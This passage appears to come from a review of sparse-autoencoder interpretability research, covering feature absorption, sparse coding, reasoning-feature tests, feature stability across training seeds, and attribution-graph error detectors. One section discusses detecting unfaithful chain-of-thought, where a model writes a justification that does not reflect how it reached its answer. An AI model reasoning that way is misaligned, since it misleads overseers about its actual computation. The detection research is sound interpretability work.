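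Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and varying size and sparsity didn't eliminate it. An inactive general feature therefore doesn't show that its concept is absent from the prompt. Absorption should cause fewer problems on truly new material, since an invented surname beginning with S has no specific feature to take over from the general one. This is an inference from the mechanism, which the first-letter test didn't check because it used only single tokens from the model's vocabulary.

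### Adding an adjective to a noun

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if features stood for separate concepts, adding "yellow" should add features and leave those for "shovel" active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on language models in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They put 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives before each noun, and recorded which features were active on the noun with and without the adjectives.

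Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's features. The loss grew with each adjective and was often greater in deeper layers. In sufficiently large sparse autoencoders trained on synthetic activations, however, the features for two concepts together were close to the union of the features for each alone, as expected.

Some of this loss is probably legitimate. For example, a feature for a noun directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. In TopK SAEs, some loss is also unavoidable, because each new feature must displace an old one. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used them. At the point of loss, about 80% had an input close to zero, which suggests that their content had faded rather than been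 actively suppressed.

Bolik and colleagues think absorption by a "yellow shovel" feature can't be the main cause of the losses, because they saw similar losses in nested SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. Their test covers only one simple kind of combination, but it is direct evidence from language models that the features of a phrase aren't simply the features of its words put together.

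Even when features add up neatly, their effects on the model's output may not. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make features reinforce or suppress one another, and proposes keeping or removing groups of features to measure this. Suppose a model gives a certain answer only if an object is both red and round. Removing "red" alone might lower the answer's log-probability by 2, and removing "round" alone might do the same. Removing both might still lower it by only 2, rather than the 4 predicted by adding the separate effects.

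### Finding the features of one input at a time

An SAE's encoder decides on each feature in a single step, without checking what the other features have already explained. That is why the plain ReLU encoder in the earlier "Paris" example made its reconstruction twice too large. Older methods, known as sparse coding, solve a separate optimisation problem for every activation. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $W$, they look for the strengths

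$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\; \tfrac12\lVert x - Wh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) starts from zero and repeats the step

$$h \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(h + \eta\, W^{\top}(x - Wh)\big)$$

The term $x - Wh$ is the part of the activation that the current strengths don't reconstruct, $\eta$ is a step size, and $S_{\eta\lambda}$ moves every strength towards zero by $\eta\lambda$. FISTA also adds momentum to reach the solution sooner. For the activation $(3, 4)$ and the features "French", "city" and "Paris", with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the first step gives strengths of 1.45, 1.95 and 2.45. After many more steps, "French" and "city" fall to zero and "Paris" rises to 4.9. FISTA avoids the double counting, but it would still select "Paris" if the model had encoded "French" and "city".

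An encoder uses one rule learned in advance to find the features in every input, instead of solving for each input separately as FISTA does. Researchers call this amortised inference, and the accuracy it loses compared with solving for each input is the amortisation gap. The gap could widen on new combinations of concepts, because the encoder is fitted to the combinations in its training data, while FISTA needs only the feature directions and the activation.

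Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. In most experiments, ten concepts were active in each input, with random strengths between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed them into fewer dimensions than there were concepts. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. The SAEs had therefore been trained on every concept, but not on these combinations.

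A simple classifier then had to tell from the features whether concept 1 was stronger than 0.5. The split punishes shortcuts, because a classifier that relied on concept 1's usual companions would do well in training and badly in the test. The researchers also matched features to true concepts and averaged the correlations, so 1 means perfect recovery. By changing the directions and the inference method separately, they could look for the source of the errors:

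| Method | Where the directions come from | How it finds the strengths | Average correlation on smaller problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | SAE training | Encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA with an SAE's directions | SAE training | Separately for each input | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Sparse coding with learned directions | Alternating between strengths and directions | Separately for each input | about 0.75–0.95 |
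| FISTA with the true directions | Given | Separately for each input | 0.83 or higher |

With the true directions, FISTA's features gave the right answer on about 97% of new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the task is solvable. Replacing only the SAE's encoder mostly made little difference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAEs' main problem is their learned directions. On problems with up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with learned directions reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations.

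TopK was an exception. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and sparse coding that started from them had a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. TopK's own encoder stayed at around 0.35–0.45 in an experiment with the same number of concepts, so the encoder appears to have been the weaker part. Replacing encoders also gave consistent gains in the paper's additional results, especially on new combinations, though it closed only part of the gap. The directions therefore don't fully explain the poor results on new combinations.

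Extra data helped sparse coding much more than SAEs. With 100 concepts, its correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. ReLU and TopK SAEs barely improved with up to 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

With 5,000 or more concepts, neither method found the right directions. A TopK SAE activated about ten features per input, the right number, but only 3% of them were correct. These larger tests used 5,000 training examples with ten active concepts each, so in a test with 10,000 concepts, each would appear only about five times on average. Part of the failure may therefore come from too little data. SAEs for language models train on far more examples.

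Barin-Pacela and colleagues have demonstrated the SAEs' failure on new combinations only on synthetic data. Their language-model experiments used eight standard text-classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, and did not test new combinations. On Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with a linear probe on the raw activations. They know of no public benchmark that withholds chosen combinations of concepts from natural text.

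Results from another older algorithm give less reason to expect large gains. KSVD is about 20 years old and also alternates between directions and strengths. Stanford AI Lab describes a version that runs about 10,000 times faster than a naive implementation and did about as well as SAEs on all six measures of the SAEBench benchmark, including absorption. The researchers suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit. Both look for a sparse description, so they may merge concepts for the same reason.

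Anthropic's researchers chose SAEs in 2023 partly because they feared that iterative methods were "too strong", meaning they could recover features the model can't access. If so, a method that better recovers what an activation contains would not necessarily better explain what the model does with it.

### How many concepts can be active together

Any method has a limit on how many concepts it can separate within one activation. For nonlinear methods such as FISTA, the number of dimensions needed to identify $k$ active concepts out of $N$ is roughly proportional to $k\ln(N/k)$. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of 100 active concepts out of a million. Ignoring constant factors, identifying them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of a typical model.

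By the same formula, identifying 500 active concepts requires about 3,800 dimensions. In the researchers' simulations, the real threshold was around twice as high, which would raise the requirement to about 7,600. So if attention gathered 500 concepts at one token of a long prompt, even a perfect dictionary might be unable to identify them all. Nobody knows how many concepts are active at such a token, and the formula assumes nearly random directions.

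Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an SAE can recover the true strengths. They assume an SAE that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, and no sparsity penalty. If the model stores concepts as opposite directions or as the corners of regular polygons, they prove that one optimal SAE uses exactly the true directions. Its strengths can still be wrong:

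| Arrangement of three concepts | True strengths | Strengths the SAE recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The first has its own dimension, the other two are opposites | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| All three are 120 degrees apart in a plane | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the first case, the strongest concept falls to second place, and another disappears. The activation is the same as it would be if the true strengths were 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so no other method could tell the difference. In the second case, two of the three active concepts vanish. These errors disappear when concepts are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE then recovers everything, but an activation that combines several parts of a prompt has several concepts active at once.

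They propose giving the entries of an activation different weights in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \gamma_i^2\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Entries where many concepts interfere get a small weight $\gamma_i$, and entries dominated by a single concept get a weight near 1. Because the true concepts are unknown, the researchers estimate the weights from variance, which tends to be higher when a single concept dominates. On synthetic data with many concepts active at once, the weighted SAE recovered the true strengths more accurately.

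The weighting raised the average score for automatic feature descriptions by 3.8 percentage points on the language model Pythia-160M, with gains in all 12 layers. A feature for "red circle" is easy to describe and could also score highly, so the improvement doesn't show that the weighting produces separate features for "red" and "circle".

The remaining evidence from synthetic data is discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

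### The case for larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They imagine a person whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. If this person had a tiny vocabulary, "sidewalktree" would be a useful word. But describing a tree alone would take two words, "sidewalktree" and a word for "no sidewalk", instead of just "tree". As the vocabulary grows, separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" become the better choice.

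They prove a version of this for sparse dictionaries. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs in which concept $i$ is active, with the concepts numbered from the most common to the rarest, a well-fitted dictionary with $m$ features approximately recovers concept $i$ whenever

$$p_i \;\ge\; C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. A larger dictionary makes the sum on the right smaller, so it recovers more concepts. The proof requires that every concept often appears without any given other one and that strengths vary freely. The dictionary must also be allowed the right number of active features. Red circles and blue squares with varying strengths fit these conditions, but the proof measures only reconstruction error and doesn't include the L1 penalty that made pairs attractive. Rare concepts have no guarantee.

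Another theorem covers concepts that always occur with a more general one. It predicts that a general feature lost to absorption should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responded to at least 88% of the inputs beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still responded to every "ah" input but to only 24–39% of the others, and more specific features responded in its place. Recovery of the general "a" concept improved again in much larger dictionaries.

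The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Too strict a limit on active features may therefore cause much of the damage. *Sparse but Wrong* similarly argues that too low an L0 makes SAEs learn incorrect features and that most SAEs in use have this problem. It reports the expected signs of this problem in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

These results seem to contradict those of Chanin and colleagues, who didn't eliminate absorption by varying dictionary size or sparsity. The difference may come from the models, since a vector for a whole text differs from an activation for one token. It may also come from the range of sizes, because the Gemma dictionaries in the first-letter test had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. Increasing dictionary size and L0 is a promising remedy, but nobody has shown that it removes absorption from the token-level dictionaries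 used to explain prompts.

### Animals and attributes

A deeper objection, raised in online debates among interpretability researchers, is that sparse parts may be the wrong thing to look for. For example, a model that draws animals might have two halves. The first half turns the request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the second half draws an animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each drawing shows only one of many possible animals. But the second half works only from the 50 attributes and never uses the concept of a giraffe.

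Attributes such as size and furriness aren't sparse, since every animal has some degree of each. They are useful because they vary independently and can describe things outside the training data. If someone set them to the values for a unicorn, the model would draw one even if it had never seen one in training. A dictionary of familiar animals would have no feature for unicorns. On this view, the sparsity penalty can steer an SAE away from the variables that let a model handle new combinations.

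One reply is that language models do many different tasks. A model reading about elephants doesn't need the variables that track Latin grammar or computer code. The variables for any one task may all be active together, but most tasks are absent from any given text, so the variables are sparse overall. A dictionary of limited size also doesn't have room for 1,000 features for every task like representing animals, and 50 attributes may work better. Sparse features can then be useful summaries, because only a few matter for any one prompt. The critic answers that a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions isn't a compact summary, even if most of its entries are zero.

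A later version of the objection has a model use both descriptions. Some parts of it look up facts about elephants, and others respond to size, whether of animals, houses or economies. If 50 attribute directions span the space that holds all 1,000 animals, the activation $x$ can be written in either of two ways:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i\, u_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \sum_{j=1}^{50} b_j\, v_j$$

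The $u_i$ are the animal directions and the $v_j$ are the attribute directions. Adding both sums gives $2x$. A dictionary could halve all the strengths, but then the strengths would no longer match the values the model's components read. An attribution graph built from animals would link a component that reads "size" to every animal that can appear, and one built from attributes would link a lookup of facts about elephants to 50 attributes.

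Other researchers doubted that such a model has a concept of an elephant. They argued that if an elephant is only the sum of its attributes, the attributes are the basic units, and a dictionary should learn those. If the model can distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant from a tiny, furry, pink rabbit, it must have a separate direction for each animal, and a dictionary of animals and attributes can describe both. The critic replied that parts of the model can depend on the "elephant" direction even if it is a sum of attributes, and that any single dictionary will make some of those parts look needlessly complicated.

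The best evidence in this debate comes from a control experiment in which researchers trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights, then compared the features. If the features reflected only patterns in the text, the two sets should have looked alike. Instead, most features from the random copy were unreadable, and the best ones tracked single tokens. The trained model's better features therefore depended on something it had learned, though the experiment didn't test whether the model computes with those features or with a denser set of variables.

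## Tests on reasoning traces and other long texts

A feature can reflect something the model has learned and still track only the wording of a text. This is easy to miss in worked solutions, because written reasoning has its own vocabulary ("wait", "therefore", "let us assume"). Researchers have reported many "reasoning features" that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to anything beyond the wording. None of the features examined in detail met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

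### How "therefore" can pass for reasoning

Suppose a feature is active with strength 5 on the word "therefore" and on nothing else. We take many 64-token pieces of maths solutions and as many pieces of ordinary web text. If the word occurs in 40% of the solution pieces and 2% of the web pieces, the feature's peak strength averages 2.0 on solutions and 0.1 on web text. A common way to rank features is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

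$$d = \frac{2.0 - 0.1}{1.8} \approx 1.05$$

In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, the 100 top-ranked features had average values of 0.68 to 1.04, so this one-word detector would easily rank among them. Yet it would activate on "parking is free and therefore scarce" but not on a proof that uses "so" throughout.

Steering wouldn't reveal that a supposed reasoning feature represents only the word "therefore". Strengthening the feature makes the output look more like reasoning, because the model writes "therefore" more often and may then draw a conclusion, since one usually follows the word.

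Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity encourages this. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over many other directions. The random part stands for all the different ways of writing the same reasoning. Even if the dictionary contains every one of these directions, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ reduces each strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero.

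For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with 100 directions for the random part. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75. The random part has the same total size as the cue, but its strength along any one direction is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25. On average, its strength exceeds the cut-off in about one of the 100 directions, and the code retains about 0.2% of the random part's squared length. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

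The calculation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model represented backtracking, for example, with one consistent direction, the same penalty would preserve that direction as readily as it preserves the one for "wait". Ma and colleagues offer the theory only as motivation, so their argument depends on their experiments.

### Trying to break the candidates

The experiments used six open models and covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each of the 100 top-ranked features in a combination, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. The insertions made 45% to 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the combination.

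That range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations the paper covers in most detail, an average of 44% of candidates responded strongly and another 30% moderately or weakly. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the words and graded each feature by its largest response, which makes an effect easier to find.

The remaining 26% were better candidates, since a few words weren't enough to activate them. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini wrote a description of what it detects and texts that fitted the description but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the solutions that had activated the feature most, keeping the reasoning but changing the style. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced at least half of the peak activation seen on the original solutions, and a paraphrase did if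 activation fell below 5% of that peak. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples of both kinds.

None of the 248 features passed the tests. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". In the paper's example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates a feature because the complaint begins with "Okay, the biggest issue".

This is strong evidence against calling a feature a reasoning feature just because it is more active on solutions, but much weaker evidence that dictionaries miss reasoning altogether. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that a feature may respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning. An adversary with ten attempts might also find counterexamples to well-named features, so it would be useful to run the same procedure on a feature for the Golden Gate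 Bridge. The ICML version of the paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, accordingly advises caution about claims that a single feature represents reasoning.

A 64-token piece of text is about 50 words, which is often too short to contain both a reasoning step and the earlier result it depends on. A feature that tracks the state of a long solution would therefore have been hard to notice.

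The steering results add little. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B by adding each of three features at twice its highest normal strength. In their abstract, they call the changes in accuracy minimal, but some of the drops were large. Accuracy fell from 26.7% to 10.0% on a set of competition maths problems with one feature, and from 37.9% to 13.6% on difficult science questions with another. The science questions have four options, so 13.6% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the intervention disrupted the model more generally.

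### Moving features between prompts

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein draw a more positive conclusion from a different kind of test. They gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset in two forms. The step-by-step prompt had three worked solutions before the problem, and the direct prompt had only the problem. At the last token, in layer 2, they replaced some of the feature strengths from the direct prompt with those from the step-by-step prompt and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer.

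In Pythia-2.8B, the swap mostly raised the log-probability of the right answer. With the larger of two dictionaries, moving two features raised it by more than 3.2, which makes the answer about 25 times as probable. In Pythia-70M, the swap gave no reliable benefit and often made the right answer less probable.

The gain in the larger model shows that the step-by-step prompt leaves something useful in the activation, but it doesn't show that this is reasoning. Chen and colleagues took the activation before the model had written any steps, and the three worked examples also show what an answer looks like. If the moved features only made numbers in general more probable, wrong numbers would gain probability along with the right one. Comparing the gain for the right answer with the gain for plausible wrong answers would distinguish this effect from reasoning.

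In Pythia-2.8B, Chen and colleagues found that swapping features chosen at random often worked better than swapping those that differed most between the two prompts, which makes it harder to credit particular features. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But some of the gain could come from replacing the activation with a reconstruction, regardless of which features are swapped. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt. Feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in the other, so a swap makes sense only if the same dictionary encodes both activations.

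Chen and colleagues also report that step-by-step prompts made features in the larger model more interpretable. The average score for automatic descriptions was 0.056 with these prompts and −0.013 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.056 means the typical description was almost useless for predicting a feature's activity.

### Judging an answer by the shape of its graph

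Other researchers look for signs of error in the attribution graph as a whole, without naming its features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to unfaithful reasoning, in which the steps a model writes don't reflect how it reached its answer. For instance, a model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it.

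An earlier method that traces every token of a written solution ran out of memory on two of the four datasets in Shen and colleagues' study. They therefore select a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. They trace a small graph from the last selected token, using only features at the selected tokens as sources.

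A neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector, and a second sequence of vectors comes from the model's ordinary activations on the same sentences. The detector measures the mismatch between the two sequences and treats a large one as a sign of unfaithfulness. It classified 69% to 78% of the solutions correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the written text.

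The detector benefits from the graphs, since replacing the network that processes them lowered its average accuracy from 75.5% to 65.5%. But the researchers trained it to produce small mismatches on solutions that people had labelled faithful and large ones on the rest. Those people judged observable signs of unfaithfulness, and nobody has an independent record of how the model reached each answer. The detector therefore learns to match human judgements, which may be wrong about the model's computation.

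Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, study prompts that are closer to long, compositional ones. They examine systems that search for documents and put them in the prompt, using questions whose answers require combining several passages. For each of three question sets, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama-3 8B. The graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and more connections than those for incorrect answers, where influence was more concentrated on a few tokens. A classifier trained on the graphs recognised correct answers 11.5% more accurately, on average, than the model did when asked to judge its own answer.

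Guo and colleagues call the incorrect answers "unfaithful", but they labeled answers only by whether another language model judged them correct. This doesn't measure faithfulness, because a model can ignore the documents and still answer correctly, or follow them closely and answer incorrectly. The number of tokens also affects a graph's depth and density, so a fair comparison has to match correct and incorrect cases by token count.

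Their intervention is more informative than the classifier. In the graphs, wrong answers seemed to rely too little on the question and too early on the documents. The researchers therefore increased attention within the question and reduced attention to the documents in the early layers. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer being written. Accuracy on 667 questions with a mixture of useful and irrelevant passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. The researchers had used the same questions to find the problem, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Still, it suggests that the graphs reflect something that affects accuracy, even though they were built with attention frozen.

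### Wrong lines of code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2-2B writes and uses the graph's shape to predict whether the line is correct. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong line gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50%. Its classifier scored 80% on Python, 72% on C++ and 68% on Java. Methods based on the model's confidence scored between 43% and 58%.

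The labels may account for part of this advantage. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labeled the lines under a rule that once a line violates the task's requirements, all later lines count as wrong. A line near the end of a program is therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, even if nothing is wrong with it. Graphs also tend to grow as the text before a line gets longer, and the classifier's inputs include the total number of active features. The classifier could thus do fairly well by estimating how far into the program a line is.

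The study's most encouraging result is that the score rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute this to richer internal activity, but here too, position could produce a similar rise. A comparison with a classifier given only the line number would help show whether it did. The signal also transferred poorly between languages. A classifier trained on Java scored 55% on Python.

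In one case, the researchers went beyond prediction and identified a feature involved in a coding error. The model had written a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, but one line failed to shrink the range and could make the program run forever. When the researchers switched off a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching", the model wrote the correct line. An explanation needs this kind of result, but this is only one example, and the program is short and very common.

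### What the shortcuts leave out

All of these studies limit the text or the graph in some way:

| Study | Material | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Written reasoning | Pieces of 64 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Maths word problems | At most 256 tokens, with features from the last token only |
| Shen and colleagues | Written reasoning | A few selected tokens per sentence |
| Guo and colleagues | Questions with retrieved documents | Features merged by token |
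| He and colleagues | Generated code | No prompts over 550 characters, and at most 8,192 features per graph |

A limit of 550 characters, or roughly 90 English words, excludes most prompts for which a method like this would be useful. The excluded tasks are also probably harder on average, because they take longer to describe. The reported accuracy therefore applies to short tasks, and its rise with program length doesn't show that the method would work on long prompts.

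Selecting tokens makes it possible to analyze longer texts but can remove part of the mechanism. Shen and colleagues begin by discarding the most predictable tokens in each sentence, which will often include punctuation. In the two-layer model that answered questions about who lives where, the comma after each fact held both the address and the answer, so a graph without commas would miss the lookup.

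Token selection also affected the detector's average accuracy, which fell from 75.5% to 65.5% when Shen and colleagues selected tokens only by the model's uncertainty. Their full selection rule therefore keeps more of the information that predicts the labels. This result can't establish whether the rule keeps the tokens that the model relied on, because the memory limits that made selection necessary also prevent a comparison with full graphs on two of the datasets.

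Guo and colleagues merge the features at each token, which keeps every token but loses the features' names. Their graphs can show that a passage influenced the answer, but not which concepts it contributed. Merging tokens into turns makes graphs smaller while keeping features that people can read.

Keeping only part of a graph does less damage to an error detector than to an explanation. A detector can succeed if the remaining part usually looks different when the answer is wrong, even if it doesn't show what caused the error. An explanation has to include the steps that produced the particular answer, and a single missing step can make it wrong.

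### Finding patterns in books and other collections

Some uses of SAEs don't require those steps. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues describe using SAEs to generate hypotheses about large collections of text, such as which concepts in a news headline predict how many people click on it. Researchers can label each headline with its features and look for those that go with more clicks. Such a feature might represent protests, surprise or direct requests. The researchers may already know these concepts well without knowing which ones predict clicks.

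Peng and colleagues also count explaining a language model's output as discovery, but that requires different evidence from testing a hypothesis about headlines. The headline hypothesis succeeds if its concept predicts clicks on new headlines, even if the language model doesn't use that concept. But a concept can't explain a model's answer unless the model used it, however well it fits the text. The "therefore" feature would be a useful discovery about how people write solutions but a poor explanation of how a model solves problems.

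Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues at Pageshift Entertainment (2026) used much longer texts than any of the studies above. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write whole books. The training data contains about 6,000 public-domain books, each preceded by a prompt and a detailed plan. The median example is about 89,000 tokens long, and they truncated the longest ones at 262,144 tokens.

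The researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for recurring operations in book writing. They search for features that are active in recognisable contexts and test whether changing those features changes the relative probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Long texts help because a book contains many instances of the same operation. If a feature were active wherever a narrator withholds something from the reader, a researcher could collect hundreds of such passages and check that description of the feature against them, without having to explain how any one chapter came about.

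The model's chapters also follow their plans less closely as the book goes on, with scores falling from 73% for the first chapter to 51% for the last one evaluated. A feature that affects the next word can't by itself explain this decline. To explain why a late chapter departs from its plan, a researcher would have to trace the plan's influence across tens of thousands of tokens and find where it was lost. Zierstek and colleagues separately examine attention to see whether the prose continues to draw on the plan.

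## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

All these results come from particular dictionaries. Training a second dictionary on the same layer of the same model produces a new list of features, which may not include the first dictionary's feature for passages in which a narrator withholds something. An explanation built from the first dictionary would then depend partly on chance. Researchers also trained many dictionaries on short passages, and one trained on long passages might describe the same long prompt with different features.

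### What agreement could mean

Let the columns of $D$ and $D'$ be the directions of two dictionaries, and let $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ be the feature strengths they give for an activation $x$. In the strongest kind of agreement, the dictionaries have the same features in a different order:

$$D' = D\,\Pi, \qquad f(x) = \Pi\, f'(x)$$

where $\Pi$ is a matrix that only reorders. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability in nearly these terms. Independent training runs on unlimited data must give approximately the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign.

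Containment is weaker. The larger dictionary has every feature of the smaller one, plus others.

Translation is a still weaker form of agreement, in which each feature in one dictionary corresponds to a combination of features in the other, so that $D \approx D'M$ for some matrix $M$. A dictionary usually has enough directions to build any vector, so such an $M$ almost always exists, and translation means little without a limit on $M$. It becomes interesting when each column of $M$ has only a few nonzero entries. For example, a feature for Einstein might translate into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

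Two dictionaries can be equally useful even if none of their features correspond. Such dictionaries may be good enough for finding patterns in headlines, but not for explaining a model's answer.

### Matching features one to one

The usual way to compare directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose dictionaries A and B have three features each, with these similarities:

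| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If we match each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and B2 is left over. A one-to-one matching can use B1 only once. Of the six possible matchings, the one with the highest total pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, giving 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.40 = 2.22. Pairing A1 with B1 uses the highest number in the table, 0.95, but leaves A2 with B2, so the total is only 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.95. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all, which matters when each dictionary has 32,768 features.

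The algorithm pairs every feature, so it pairs A3 with B3 even though they have little in common. Researchers therefore set a similarity threshold, usually 0.7. Here, two of A's three features pass it.

Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never come close to a cosine similarity of 0.7. But two features that meet this threshold can still differ a good deal, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, at which each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

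### The same data from a different start

A "seed" determines the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in this seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

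Comparing more separately trained SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these "orphan" features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of about 0.1 and responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. Being easy to interpret therefore doesn't mean that a feature would appear in another run.

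In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on a middle layer of GPT-2 to find which features fail to reappear. They recorded how often each feature had a close match in the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in roughly three quarters of the runs.

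That is much better than 42%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match too. The GPT-2 dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Active features per token | Variance explained | Recur in almost every run | Recur in almost none |
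|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The type of dictionary that reconstructs worst is the most consistent across separate training runs. Training the TopK SAEs for longer reduced their share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

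Unstable features tend to be rarer and more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. They also matter less individually. Removing a random set of stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for their rarity. This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that, of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage in a GPT-2 SAE, 47 had no counterpart in a second run. Those features mostly described the massive activations at a few tokens, so the results may depend on how each study treats such tokens.

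The unstable features from different runs lie largely in the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 concepts ordinary directions and placed 20 more in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs found the same plane but divided it into different features.

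If real models behave like this, an explanation that refers to a group of features may still hold when the seed changes, even if one that refers to a single feature does not. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable features arise this way.

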